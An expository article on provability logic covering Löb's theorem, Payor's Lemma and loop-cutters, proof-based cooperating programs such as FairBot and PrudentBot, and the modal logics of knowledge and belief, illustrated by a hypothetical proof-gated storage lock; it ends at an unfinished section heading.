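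More realistic cases behave the same way. Suppose the fast function is the only route to the forbidden parts of the disk, so that T proves ¬g → s. If the function is harmless and T can prove g → s, then T proves s and the lock opens. If the function is dangerous, T may prove that opening the lock leads to a forbidden write, g → ¬s. Then s is equivalent to ¬g, so g ↔ □s again becomes g ↔ □¬g, and hence g ↔ □⊥. If T is consistent, the lock stays shut and no forbidden write occurs. But T cannot prove either fact, because a proof of either would give it a proof of its own consistency.

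In all these cases, the missing assumption is that T is consistent. An inconsistent T would prove everything, including g → s, so T proves □⊥ → g and therefore ¬g → ¬□⊥. Any argument that the lock stays shut must therefore establish or assume that T is consistent. When T refutes s, this assumption is also sufficient. If T proved s as well, it would be inconsistent, so T with the added axiom ¬□⊥ proves ¬□s and hence ¬g. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes its author's surprise at needing a consistency assumption to show that a program like FairBot defects against one that always defects. In hindsight the author found this obvious, because the program defects only if there is no proof.

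### What an unprovable refusal costs

The prover doesn't need a proof of ¬g, since it stays locked by default, but another machine may need one. For example, Barasz and colleagues describe PrudentBot, a program that cooperates only if it finds proofs that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The second proof shows that the opponent is able to refuse, and requiring it lets PrudentBot take advantage of programs that cooperate with everyone.

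FairBot does defect against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove it. PrudentBot therefore looks for the proof of defection in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It then cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. If it looked for both proofs in PA, it would not cooperate with a copy of itself, because PA could not prove that the copy ever defects.

A single consistency axiom is not always enough. A comment under *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates exactly when PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. The corresponding rule for the lock is g ↔ □□s. If T is sound, this rule is as safe as the original, because soundness can be applied twice. But when s is ⊥, g is equivalent to □□⊥. To prove ¬g, T with the added axiom ¬□⊥ would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. For the same reason, PrudentBot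 defects against this program, even though the program would never cooperate with a defector.

The designer could try to make refusals provable by adding consistency to the rule. The rule g ↔ (□s ∧ ¬□⊥) unlocks exactly when s is provable and T is consistent. If T refutes s, then □s implies □⊥, so the two conditions conflict and T proves ¬g. But under this rule T can never prove a grant, since g implies that T is consistent. The same comment lists this among the conditions that are safe against every opponent if PA is sound, and it notes that a program using it does not cooperate with itself. A program can find a proof of s by searching, but it cannot test for consistency before it unlocks, because no finite search can confirm that T will never prove a contradiction.

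A time limit is more practical. Suppose the prover checks only proofs of up to N symbols and then stops for good. If it finds nothing, T can prove ¬g by checking all those proofs one by one, without assuming consistency. The proof of ¬g must be long, because one much shorter than N would yield a proof of g → s within the limit, and the prover would find it and unlock. In the discussion of *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, one commenter takes the incompleteness results to mean that proofs of a given size can rule out other proofs only up to some limited size, and attributes much of the strangeness to the box, which counts proofs of any length.

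Another participant in that discussion worried about a closely related rule that seemed self-destructive, under which an agent cooperates if it can prove that there is no good argument for cooperating. The if-rule has the same feature, since a proof that the prover never unlocks would cause it to unlock. The respondent answered that, by Löb's theorem, the agent never finds such a proof, but conceded that the construction may work only because two oddities cancel out: the conditional is true for the wrong reason when the agent refuses, and the agent cannot prove that it refuses. This answers the worry if T is consistent. If T is inconsistent, the search would eventually find a proof of g → s for any s, and the lock would open.

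### Payor's loop-cutter

James Payor uses the two-way rule for a different purpose in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*. His "loop-cutter" is a sentence X with ⊢ X ↔ □(X → A), where A is a goal. Payor describes X as a mechanism that activates if its activation provably leads to A. This formula is the two-way rule with X in place of g and A in place of s.

The name comes from situations in which two machines wait for each other. Suppose the storage prover should unlock the function if a backup machine will record every write, and the backup machine starts recording once it has a proof that the prover unlocks. Let A be "the prover unlocks" and B "the backup machine records", so that ⊢ □A → B. If the prover waits for a proof of B, neither machine has an obvious place to start. Payor's construction introduces X with ⊢ X ↔ □(X → B) and has the prover unlock if X is provable,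 so that ⊢ □X → A. The proof then runs as follows:

1. By line 4 of the earlier table, X implies □X, and by the third principle □X implies □□X.
2. Since □X implies A, □□X implies □A, which implies B. So ⊢ X → B.
3. By necessitation ⊢ □(X → B), and therefore ⊢ X.
4. Necessitation gives ⊢ □X, so ⊢ A. Necessitation again gives ⊢ □A, so ⊢ B.

Both machines act, and the proof never uses Löb's theorem.

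Payor then uses the method to prove Löb's theorem, which assumes ⊢ □A → A for a single sentence A. He pictures A as an action that is blocked until A is proved. Let X satisfy ⊢ X ↔ □(X → A). By line 6 of the earlier table, X implies □A, and □A implies A by assumption, so ⊢ X → A. Necessitation gives ⊢ □(X → A), so ⊢ X, and therefore ⊢ A.

The proof needs both directions of the loop-cutter if its only other tools are those of K4, the modal logic with necessitation, distribution and the third principle. K4 allows a model with a single world that is visible from itself, where □φ has the same truth value as φ. Let A be false there, so that □A → A is true.

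- If X is true, □(X → A) is false. The direction □(X → A) → X holds and the direction X → □(X → A) fails.
- If X is false, □(X → A) is true. The direction X → □(X → A) holds and the direction □(X → A) → X fails.

In each case the premise about A and one direction of the loop-cutter hold, but A is false, so neither direction is enough on its own. The model also contains no complete loop-cutter, because at this world X ↔ □(X → A) reduces to X ↔ ¬X, which no truth value satisfies. Arithmetic excludes such a world because the diagonal lemma guarantees that a loop-cutter exists for every A.

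In GL the premise ⊢ □A → A is sufficient, since Löb's theorem gives ⊢ A directly, without using X. No world in a GL model is visible from itself.

The loop-cutter is also related to the sentence L from the previous section's proof of Löb's theorem, for which ⊢ L ↔ (□L → A). If X is □L, then L is equivalent to X → A, and putting a box on each side gives X ↔ □(X → A), so □L is a loop-cutter. Conversely, if X is a loop-cutter and L is X → A, then □L is equivalent to X, so L is equivalent to □L → A. The two constructions differ only in whether the self-referring sentence is the boxed one or the one inside the box.

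Payor noticed the resemblance himself. He had hoped his constructions would extend to cases that Löb's theorem does not cover, but after writing them down he remarked that the core mechanism echoes the theorem and that he was now confused about why they might work better. In a note added near the top of *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, he concedes that they may be closer to simply using Löb's theorem than he first thought. In a follow-up, he partly returned to his original view, writing that the constructions do seem better founded than an approach based on Löb's theorem, although he did not yet have a good explanation.

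## Acting on verified trustworthiness: Payor's Lemma

Payor's loop-cutter proves a goal A using a second sentence X, which is there only to refer to itself. Payor's Lemma needs no second sentence, because the goal itself has the self-referring form. It states that if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x. The mathematician Andrew Critch published the lemma in February 2023 in his post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a few weeks before Payor described the loop-cutter.

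The premise is easier to read from the inside out. In the example of the storage prover and the backup machine, let x be "the prover unlocks the function and the backup machine records every write". Verifying a sentence here means finding a proof of it in T.

- □x → x means that if x is verified, x happens. The two machines are then reliable about x.
- □(□x → x) means that this reliability is itself verified.
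- □(□x → x) → x means that if the reliability is verified, x happens.

A designer can make the premise true by programming each machine to search for a proof of □x → x and to do its part if it finds one. T has a description of both programs, so T proves the premise. By the lemma, T also proves x, although neither program acts unconditionally.

### The proof

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
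| 1 | x → (□x → x) | ordinary logic |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | necessitation and distribution, from 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the premise |
| 4 | □x → x | ordinary logic, from 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | necessitation, from 4 |
| 6 | x | ordinary logic, from 3 and 5 |

Line 1 is trivial because if x happens anyway, then it happens if verified. By line 2, if x is verified, so is the machines' reliability about x. Line 4 follows from line 2 and the premise, and is the sentence each machine is searching for. Once T has proved line 4, the machines' reliability about x is verified, and applying the premise again gives x.

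The proof of Payor's Lemma uses only two principles of □, necessitation and distribution. Löb's proof also needs the third principle, □φ → □□φ, and a sentence L from the diagonal lemma. Applying Payor's Lemma here still involves self-reference, because the machines' programs have to mention proofs about what the machines themselves will do. The designer builds this self-reference into x before the proof starts.

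Line 4 is also the premise of Löb's theorem, so anyone who has that theorem could stop there and conclude x. For provability in T, the premises of Payor's Lemma and Löb's theorem are equivalent, because Löb's theorem and line 2 together make □(□x → x) equivalent to □x. They need not be equivalent when the box has only necessitation and distribution. In a model with a single world that can see itself and where x is false, □x → x is true but □(□x → x) → x is false. Payor's Lemma therefore needs a stronger premise about the machines than Löb's theorem does, but it holds for any box with necessitation and distribution.

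A reader commenting on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* proves the lemma with possible worlds instead. Assume the premise holds at every world, and suppose x is false at some world u. By the premise, □(□x → x) is also false at u, so some world v visible from u has □x true and x false. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning shows that x is false at some world visible from v. But □x is true at v, so x is true at every world visible from v. This is a contradiction, so x is true at every world.

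### From a two-way premise to a one-way premise

The lemma originally assumed the equivalence ⊢ x ↔ □(□x → x). Critch noticed that the proof never uses the direction from x to □(□x → x) and rewrote the lemma with the weaker premise.

Any x that satisfies the weaker, one-way premise also satisfies the two-way one. Line 5 proves □(□x → x) and line 6 proves x. When T proves two sentences, it also proves that they are equivalent, so ⊢ x ↔ □(□x → x).

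This holds only because the premise is a theorem, not merely true. Consider the model in which world b is visible from world a and nothing is visible from b, with x true at a and false at b. At a, the sentence □(□x → x) is false, since □x → x fails at b. The one-way premise is therefore true at a, while its converse is false. The premise fails at b, so it is not a theorem and the lemma does not apply.

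A single x also covers less than an agent's general policy. Suppose many machines ask the storage prover to unlock the function, each promising to record the writes. For a given machine, let f be "the prover unlocks" and o be "the machine records". A one-way policy modeled on the lemma is □(□f → o) → f. Under this policy, the prover unlocks if T proves that, if the prover's unlocking is provable in T, the machine records.

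A prover that unlocks for everyone satisfies this policy with every machine, including one that never records anything. The free equivalence does not help here, because with such a machine the joint outcome is false and the machine does not act on verified reliability, so the premise of the lemma is not a theorem. As with the rule □(g → s) → g in the previous section, the if-direction makes the prover act when the condition is verified but does not stop it from acting otherwise.

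The designer has to add caution separately, as the condition f → □(□f → o). If T refutes o, then □f → o is equivalent in T to ¬□f. A consistent T never proves that a sentence has no proof, so it cannot prove □f → o, and the prover keeps the function locked for machines that do not record.

### Groups whose members use different theories

Critch wanted to apply the lemma to groups. His theorem covers three agents, and the same argument works for any number. Let A be the sentence "the first agent cooperates", with B and C defined likewise for the second and third agents, and let E be A ∧ B ∧ C, "everyone cooperates". Each agent reasons in its own theory, and all three theories extend PA. Let □_A φ mean that the first agent's theory proves φ, with □_B and □_C defined likewise, and let □_E φ mean that all three theories prove φ.

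The theorem assumes that PA proves one condition for each agent:

1. □_A(□_E E → E) → A
2. □_B(□_E E → E) → B
3. □_C(□_E E → E) → C

Each agent thus cooperates if its own theory proves that the group is reliable about E. The conclusion is ⊢ E. The proof joins the three conditions with "and". If all three theories prove □_E E → E, then A, B and C all hold, which by the definitions of E and □_E is

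⊢ □_E(□_E E → E) → E.

This is the premise of Payor's Lemma with E in place of x, so ⊢ E.

□_E satisfies necessitation and distribution, as the lemma requires. Necessitation holds because all three extensions prove whatever PA proves. Distribution holds because if all three prove both φ → ψ and φ, all three prove ψ. Critch adds that if each theory extends PA by finitely many axioms, □_E is provability in a single theory. That theory adds one axiom to PA, the disjunction of three sentences, each of which is the conjunction of one agent's extra axioms. PA with this axiom proves a sentence exactly when all three extensions prove it.

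*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* counts about 6 lines of logic for this approach, against about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem. Most of the difference comes from including the proof of Löb's theorem in the count. Once that theorem is proved, a simpler condition is enough, namely that each agent cooperates if its theory proves E. Combining these conditions gives ⊢ □_E E → E, and Löb's theorem, which also holds for □_E, gives ⊢ E. The shorter proof is more useful for a box that doesn't satisfy Löb's theorem than in PA, where the theorem needs to be proved only once.

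Critch describes the resulting cooperation as unexploitable. The three conditions guarantee this only if their converses also hold, since an agent that always cooperates satisfies its own condition. If all three agents use PA, the two-way conditions are safe in the same sense as the lock rule: as long as PA is consistent, no agent cooperates with a group that provably fails.

Even the two-way conditions can fail when the agents use theories of unequal strength. Let the first agent use PA+1 and the other two use PA. Suppose the third agent ignores its condition and always defects, so that PA proves ¬E.

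1. If all three theories proved E, then PA would prove E, and since it also proves ¬E, it would be inconsistent. PA+1 can follow this argument.
2. PA+1 has the axiom that PA is consistent, so it proves ¬□_E E.
3. A conditional with a false first half is true, so PA+1 proves □_E E → E.
4. By condition 1, the first agent cooperates.

The first agent has found the proof that its condition requires, so it cooperates with a defector. The earlier reply to this worry was that an agent never finds such a proof. That is true of proofs about the agent's own theory, but a stronger theory can prove such things about a weaker one.

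### Two versions of FairBot

With two agents, the lemma suggests a variant of FairBot. If f is "the bot cooperates" and o is "its opponent cooperates", FairBot's rule is f ↔ □o. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (March 2026) calls the variant the "Payorian FairBot". Its rule is f ↔ □(□f → o), so it cooperates exactly when T proves that if the bot's cooperation is provable, the opponent cooperates.

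A comment under *Is there only one FairBot?* gives both as short programs. FairBot passes a theorem prover the claim that the opponent cooperates when run on FairBot's code. The Payorian version passes an implication whose first half contains another call to the prover. The prover can be weak, but it must always halt and never confirm a claim that evaluates to false.

Two Payorian bots follow the rules f ↔ □(□f → o) and o ↔ □(□o → f). A short proof shows that they cooperate with each other.

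1. Since f implies □o → f, putting a box on each side gives ⊢ □f → □(□o → f). By the second bot's rule, ⊢ □f → o.
2. By necessitation, ⊢ □(□f → o). By the first bot's rule, ⊢ f.
3. Necessitation gives ⊢ □f, so ⊢ o by step 1.

Only one of the two bots needs the Payorian form. If the first is an ordinary FairBot, its rule gives ⊢ □o → f. Necessitation then gives ⊢ □(□o → f), so the second bot cooperates, and the FairBot then cooperates too.

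The March 2026 post makes the same comparison with possible worlds. To prove cooperation, it assumes that the bot defects in the starting world and derives a contradiction. If the bot defects there, its rule requires a visible world where □f is true and o is false, which the post interprets as the bot imagining its opponent. The opponent's rule then requires a further world where □o is true and f is false, which the post interprets as the imagined opponent imagining the bot. But □f in the first imagined world makes f true in the second, so the contradiction appears two worlds away from the starting world.

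For two ordinary FairBots, the author's proof needed a sentence like L from Löb's proof and had to go four worlds deep. The author took this as evidence that the Payorian bot reasons more as a person would. *How to read tableaux* (1 July 2026), by the same author, still contrasts the Payorian bot's simple mechanism with the long proof for ordinary FairBots. A tableau is a tree-shaped proof that starts from the premises and the negated conclusion and reaches a contradiction on every branch.

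The count depends partly on which rules are allowed. If a FairBot defects at one world, its opponent must defect at a world visible from there, the FairBot must defect at a further one, and so on forever. Provability models contain no endless chain of worlds, so the FairBot never defects. This argument is also short, but it relies on a special property of provability models, whereas the two-world argument doesn't even require the visibility relation to be transitive.

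### An opponent that always defects

Like FairBot, the Payorian bot defects against DefectBot, but T can prove this only with the added assumption that T is consistent. This requirement was a bigger problem for a second design in the comments under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*.

The author had proposed a Payorian PrudentBot to exploit programs that cooperate with everyone. It would imagine its opponent twice, once with a proof that PrudentBot cooperates and once with a proof that it defects, and cooperate only if the opponent matched it both times. With p for "PrudentBot cooperates", the rule is

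p ↔ (□(□p → o) ∧ □(□¬p → ¬o)).

This design was appealing partly because it tests the opponent without a third program. The original PrudentBot also checks how its opponent treats DefectBot, a choice one commenter found arbitrary.

Let the opponent be FairBot, so that o ↔ □p. The first half of the condition holds automatically. The second half becomes □(□¬p → ¬□p), which means T proves that it does not prove both p and ¬p, and so proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the whole condition reduces to □⊥. So if T is consistent, this PrudentBot defects against FairBot, although the two were supposed to cooperate.

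The author traced the problem to the bot's simulation of its opponent, where consistency does not follow from assuming it in the real match. The author called the difficulty apparently fatal and decided to stop writing down modal conditions directly. The new plan was to start with an algorithm and then look for a description of it in provability logic. One part of the algorithm would search for proofs about the consequences of each action, and the other would act on the first complete report.

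### Why the two bots are the same

On 18 July 2026 the author published a correction under the title *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*. The equivalence follows from the Payorian rule with the three principles of □:

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f → □(□f → o) | Payorian rule, left to right |
| 2 | □(□f → o) → □□(□f → o) | third principle |
| 3 | □□(□f → o) → □f | Payorian rule, right to left, with a box on each side |
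| 4 | f → □f | ordinary logic, from 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | f → □□f | third principle, from 4 |
| 6 | f → (□□f → □o) | distribution, from 1 |
| 7 | f → □o | ordinary logic, from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □o → □(□f → o) | o implies □f → o, with a box on each side |
| 9 | □o → f | Payorian rule, right to left, from 8 |

Lines 7 and 9 together imply f ↔ □o, which is FairBot's rule. The derivation is the same as the one that reduced g ↔ □(g → s) to g ↔ □s, with one more step for the extra box. The Payorian form therefore does not improve the storage prover's lock either. Under g ↔ □(□g → s), the prover still unlocks exactly when it can prove s.

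The converse requires Löb's theorem. To show that a FairBot satisfies the Payorian rule, T must prove □(□□o → o) → □o. Since □o implies □□o, the condition □(□□o → o) implies □(□o → o), which gives □o by Löb's theorem. The three principles alone are not enough, because at a single world that is visible from itself, with f and o both false, FairBot's rule holds but the Payorian rule fails.

The two-world proof is still correct, but the difference in depth comes from describing the same kind of bot in two ways. Applying the short proof to the original FairBot requires translating its rule first, and that translation relies on Löb's theorem.

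The equivalence also concerns the rules, so it doesn't cover opponents that react to a program's exact text. CliqueBot, another program in the comments under *Is there only one FairBot?*, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. A similar program could cooperate with one version of FairBot and defect against the other. JustBot cooperates if its opponent provably cooperates with FairBot, so an opponent could exploit it in a similar way by recognising FairBot's code, cooperating with FairBot, and defecting against JustBot.

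That post asks whether every program that is safe and cooperates with itself is equivalent to FairBot, provided its rule refers only to the current match. A commenter answered that this is true for rules without nested boxes. Up to equivalence, only four such rules are safe against every opponent: never cooperate, cooperate if □⊥, cooperate if □o and T is consistent, and cooperate if □o. Only the last cooperates with itself. The claim is false when nested boxes are allowed, and the earlier rule □□o is a counterexample. The Payorian rule also has nested boxes, but it is equivalent to a rule without them.

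### Demski's comparison

Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, compared the two results in *Comparing Payor and Loeb* (November 2025). In his terms from the first section, Löb's theorem lets one infer belief, □x, from trust, □(□x → x). Payor's Lemma lets one infer belief from a proof that trust makes x real.

Trust and belief coincide for provability, which is usually taken as a negative result, because a prover can trust itself about x only if it already believes x. Demski argues that the result also has a constructive use. An agent can choose a desirable x and arrange its behaviour so that □x → x is provable, and x then comes about. He describes the strategy from Löb's theorem as making good beliefs imply reality, and the strategy from Payor's Lemma as making trust in the good imply reality.

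Demski tries to turn each strategy into a general decision procedure. The Löbian procedure searches for proofs of each possible action's consequences and takes the action with the best provable result. Critch's strategy is harder to generalise because it assumes a known game in which everyone agrees what "cooperate" means. Demski constructs a Payorian procedure by analogy, but is unsure whether the analogy is right or whether the procedure covers Critch's case. For provability, the two procedures are closely related, since each theorem's premise holds only for sentences that T proves.

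Demski's main complaint about the Löbian approach is that it is fragile. An agent that is nearly certain that both PA and PA+1 are sound should not care much which one it uses, yet the choice can determine whether agents cooperate. PrudentBot, for example, needs PA+1 to cooperate with its copy. Demski hopes Payor's Lemma will be less fragile, but a Payorian condition can be just as sensitive to the choice of theory. In the group with mixed theories, the stronger theory leads an agent to cooperate when it should not.

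The equivalence between trust and belief in Löb's theorem also fails under uncertainty, because a person can be confident that their estimate of x is accurate while considering x unlikely. LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* describes the lemma as interesting partly because it might have a probabilistic version, and Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) proves one in which the box means "has a probability above a fixed threshold".

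### What the rule does not judge

A commenter on Demski's essay objects to the word "reliability". When an outcome x depends on the agent, □x → x describes the agent's willingness to bring x about once it believes x, which the commenter would call "hope". If x is bad, the same disposition is "harmful fatalism", because the agent brings about a predicted outcome that it should have prevented.

Payor's proof works whether or not x is good. Let x be "the two machines erase the disk", and suppose each machine is programmed to do its part in the erasure if it proves □x → x. The same six lines prove x, so the machines erase the disk. The commenter considers the opposite disposition for a bad outcome, □x → ¬x. If T proves this and is consistent, it cannot prove x, because it would then also prove □x and hence ¬x. But x can still happen without a proof.

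When one machine fully controls x, installing the rule has the same effect as ordering the machine to do x. The rule is useful in groups, where each machine controls only its own part. The commenter compares it to an assurance contract, in which donors promise to pay if enough others do. Signing is easier than donating unconditionally, and if everyone signs, the project is funded. But each donor must still decide beforehand whether the project deserves the money.

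For the storage machines, the corresponding question is whether E → s holds, where E now means that all the machines do their part and s is still "no forbidden write ever occurs". The lemma establishes E, so s follows if T also proves E → s, but a forbidden write follows just as directly if T proves E → ¬s. A designer who doesn't want to settle this in advance can add s to the condition for acting, so that each machine acts exactly when T proves □E → (E ∧ s).

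- If T proves E → s, the new condition is equivalent to the old one, and all the machines act.
- If T proves E → ¬s, then E ∧ s is impossible and the condition becomes □¬□E. This is false if T is consistent, so no machine acts.

The designer also has to check that the machines can bring about x. The premise is legitimate when it describes their programs. If x is a fact about the disk software that the machines do not control, none of their programs can make the premise true. Adding the premise as an axiom anyway, with the box referring to the enlarged theory, would defeat its purpose in the same way as the self-reflection axiom for s did.

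## Which modal logics leave room for self-trust

Löb's theorem rules out blanket self-trust when □ means provability in T. If □φ instead means that an agent knows or believes φ, logicians usually accept principles that fail for provability, including forms of self-trust. A designer might therefore hope to describe the storage prover using one of these readings.

The standard modal logics all contain K, so their boxes satisfy necessitation and distribution. They differ in which of these axioms they add:

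- Reflection is □φ → φ.
- Axiom 4 is □φ → □□φ, the third principle for provability. For knowledge, it means that an agent who knows φ knows that it knows φ.
- Axiom 5 is ¬□φ → □¬□φ. An agent who does not know φ knows that it does not.
- Axiom D is ¬□⊥. For belief, it means that the agent does not believe a contradiction.
- Löb's axiom is □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

The last two columns of the table show whether each logic proves reflection, and whether it proves what Demski calls trust, for every φ.

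| Logic | Added to K | Which worlds see which | □φ → φ | □(□φ → φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | nothing | no restriction | no | no |
| K4 | 4 | transitive | no | no |
| GL | Löb's axiom | transitive, no endless chains | no | no |
| S4 | reflection, 4 | transitive, every world sees itself | yes | yes |
| S5 | reflection, 5 | separate groups; within a group, every world sees every world | yes | yes |
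| KD45 | D, 4, 5 | transitive, every world sees some world, and all worlds visible from one world see each other | no | yes |

S5 is the most common logic of knowledge and KD45 the most common logic of belief. S4 has an older connection with proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 1933 Gödel translated intuitionistic logic, which ties truth to proof, into the system now called S4.

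GL does not need to assume axiom 4, □φ → □□φ, because it can derive it. Let ψ be φ ∧ □φ. Since □ψ implies □φ, φ implies □ψ → ψ. Putting a box on each side gives □φ → □(□ψ → ψ), and Löb's axiom then gives □φ → □ψ. Since ψ includes □φ, □ψ implies □□φ, so □φ → □□φ.

In S4 and S5, trust follows from reflection by necessitation. KD45 lacks reflection, but trust is still provable in it, and the proof has two cases. If □φ holds, then □(□φ → φ) holds because φ implies □φ → φ. If □φ does not hold, axiom 5 gives □¬□φ, and □(□φ → φ) follows because ¬□φ also implies □φ → φ. An agent described by KD45 therefore believes that each of its beliefs is true, although some may be false. For example, suppose b is the only world accessible from either a or b, and φ is false at a and true at b. This is a KD45 model, and at a the agent believes φ and trusts itself about φ, although φ is false there.

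### A world that sees itself

The one-world model from the previous section, in which the world is accessible from itself and x is false, separates Löb's theorem from Payor's Lemma. It is also a model of K4, because adding a box to a sentence doesn't change its truth value there.

Löb's premise, □x → x, is true in the model, but x is false, so Löb's rule, which infers x from □x → x, is not valid in K4. The rule fails even when K4 proves the premise without extra assumptions. Let A be Löb's axiom for x, □(□x → x) → □x. K4 proves □A → A, by the earlier argument that T can prove Löb's theorem about itself. But K4 does not prove A, because A is false in this model, where □(□x → x) is true and □x is false.

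The model is not a counterexample to Payor's Lemma, because the lemma's premise is false in the model. The lemma's proof uses only necessitation and distribution, so the lemma is valid in all six logics.

Adding Löb's rule to K4 gives GL. In the models used so far, this corresponds to banning endless chains of worlds. *Provability Models* (2025) describes another kind of model, which assigns a logic to each world. Requiring these logics to be closed under Löb's rule replaces the ban on endless chains, and requiring closure under necessitation replaces transitivity.

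### When Payor's premise is the same as Löb's

The previous section showed that trust and belief are equivalent for provability. GL proves this equivalence, □(□x → x) ↔ □x, so Payor's premise reduces in that logic to Löb's premise, □x → x.

In K, x implies Payor's premise, □(□x → x) → x, which in turn implies Löb's premise, □x → x. Of the other logics in the table, GL makes Payor's premise equivalent to Löb's. KD45, S4 and S5 make it equivalent to x, because they prove □(□x → x) outright. If the storage machines used the box of one of these three logics, the condition in "act if we trust ourselves about x" would always hold, so the rule would simply mean "act" and the lemma, though correct, would be of no use.

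This limits the claim that Payor's Lemma avoids Löb's theorem. The lemma's proof doesn't use Löb's theorem, but for provability in T the lemma adds no new cases of cooperation. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* describes the lemma as proved from the same modal assumptions as Löb's theorem, but the one-world model shows that weaker assumptions are enough. To get something new from the lemma, a designer needs a box that satisfies necessitation and distribution, and for which trust is neither automatic nor equivalent to belief.

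### Adding Löb's axiom to knowledge and belief

The obvious way to get both an agent's ordinary self-trust and the cooperation results that depend on Löb's theorem is to add Löb's axiom to a logic of knowledge or belief.

Adding Löb's axiom to S4 or S5 makes every formula provable. For any φ, reflection gives ⊢ □φ → φ, and necessitation gives ⊢ □(□φ → φ). Löb's axiom then gives ⊢ □φ, and reflection gives ⊢ φ.

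KD45 proves □(□φ → φ) for every φ, so adding Löb's axiom gives □φ for every φ, including □⊥, which contradicts axiom D. Axiom D conflicts with Löb's axiom even without axiom 5, by the argument that derived Gödel's second incompleteness theorem from Löb's theorem. If an agent whose beliefs satisfy Löb's axiom asserts that those beliefs are consistent, it comes to believe a contradiction.

The same conflict between GL and axiom D appears in their models. A GL model has no endless chains of accessible worlds, so if you start at any world and keep moving to accessible ones, you must eventually reach a world with access to none, where □⊥ is true. Axiom D rules out such worlds because it requires every world to have access to at least one.

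### Knowledge as a predicate

None of this makes S4, S5 or KD45 inconsistent on its own. Erasing every box from their axioms turns reflection and axiom 4 into φ → φ, axiom 5 into ¬φ → ¬φ, and D into ¬⊥. These are all tautologies, and the rules of inference derive only tautologies from tautologies, so no proof ends in ⊥. This argument doesn't work for logics that include Löb's axiom, which becomes (φ → φ) → φ, equivalent to φ.

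Problems arise when □ applies to sentences that can refer to themselves. These modal logics treat □ as an operator on formulas and have no diagonal lemma. In arithmetic, provability is a predicate of sentence codes, and the diagonal lemma applies to every predicate. In the MIRI interview *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection* (2014), Bolander explains that predicates are usually a more expressive way to represent knowledge than operators, but can introduce paradoxical sentences.

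Richard Montague proved in 1963 that a knowledge predicate with quite ordinary properties is impossible. Let Kφ mean that φ is knowable, with K a predicate of sentence codes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) states his theorem with four principles:

- Kφ → φ.
- K(Kφ → φ), so reflection is itself knowable.
- Kφ whenever φ is a theorem of arithmetic.
- K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ).

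No consistent theory that contains arithmetic has all four for every φ and ψ. The proof uses the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence λ such that ⊢ λ ↔ ¬Kλ.

| Line | The theory proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kλ → λ | reflection |
| 2 | λ → ¬Kλ | diagonal lemma |
| 3 | ¬Kλ | ordinary logic, from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | λ | diagonal lemma, from 3 |
| 5 | Kλ | lines 1 to 4, repeated inside K |

Line 5 contradicts line 3. Line 5 is justified because each ingredient of the argument for λ is knowable. The second principle covers line 1, the third covers the diagonal lemma, and the fourth covers the steps between lines. If the theory has unrestricted necessitation, line 5 follows directly from line 4. Dean (2014), in *Montague's Paradox, Informal Provability, and Explicit Modal Logic*, states this version of the result, in which reflection and necessitation alone are inconsistent for a predicate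 over arithmetic, so axiom 4 is not needed.

Belief does not require reflection, but trust in every belief leads to a similar problem. Let λ now satisfy ⊢ λ ↔ ¬□λ, where □ is a belief predicate with necessitation, distribution and trust:

1. Trust gives ⊢ □(□λ → λ), and necessitation gives ⊢ □(¬□λ → λ). Since λ follows in both cases, distribution gives ⊢ □λ.
2. By necessitation, ⊢ □□λ.
3. Since ⊢ λ → ¬□λ, step 1 also gives ⊢ □¬□λ.
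4. Steps 2 and 3 give ⊢ □⊥.

The agent therefore believes a contradiction, and with axiom D the theory is inconsistent. Again, axiom 4 plays no part.

### Operators with self-reference

People sometimes cite Montague's theorem as a reason to represent knowledge with an operator instead of a predicate. The operator is safe because the language around it is weaker. Perlis argues in *Languages with Self-Reference II* that this advantage disappears once modal logics have the same means of self-reference as predicate treatments.

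Parent (2016), in *A new modal liar*, takes a proposition q that means "this very proposition is not necessary" and writes its definition as □(q ↔ ¬□q). Using reflection for □ but not necessitation, he derives both q and ¬q. He concludes that the modal logic consisting of K and reflection is inconsistent, along with every stronger one, and that the known consistency proofs must rest on inconsistent premises.

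The derivation is valid, but this conclusion does not follow, because the derivation starts from the definition, which is not an axiom of any of these logics. It therefore shows that they prove ¬□(q ↔ ¬□q), meaning that no such q exists in their models. Erasing the boxes still shows that they are consistent. Parent answers that modal logic has no rule against such a definition. But a theory can also have no rule against adding a false axiom, and the resulting contradiction does not count against the original theory. His argument does show that anyone who wants a reflective agent cannot simply add self-reference to S5.

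Several repairs keep reflection and weaken something else. *Self-Reference and Paradox* describes one that applies the four principles only to "regular" sentences, which are translations of modal formulas. This restores consistency by limiting the predicate to the expressive power of an operator.

*Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) keeps Kφ → φ but drops the requirement that the agent know this principle. This means giving up necessitation, which would otherwise yield K(Kφ → φ). The theory T′ already works this way if Kφ means that φ has a proof in T, because T′ has reflection for T among its axioms but T cannot prove it in general.

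Another approach restricts necessitation directly. In 1960 John Myhill allowed only arithmetical sentences as its premises. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) presents a paradox that defeats this restriction, and instead restricts the rule by where the premise comes from. This gives a weakened S4 for a knowledge predicate, and the system is consistent with arithmetic. Dean also rejects unrestricted necessitation, arguing that it hides an intuitively invalid principle about when a proof exists.

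### Ahrenbach's replacement logics

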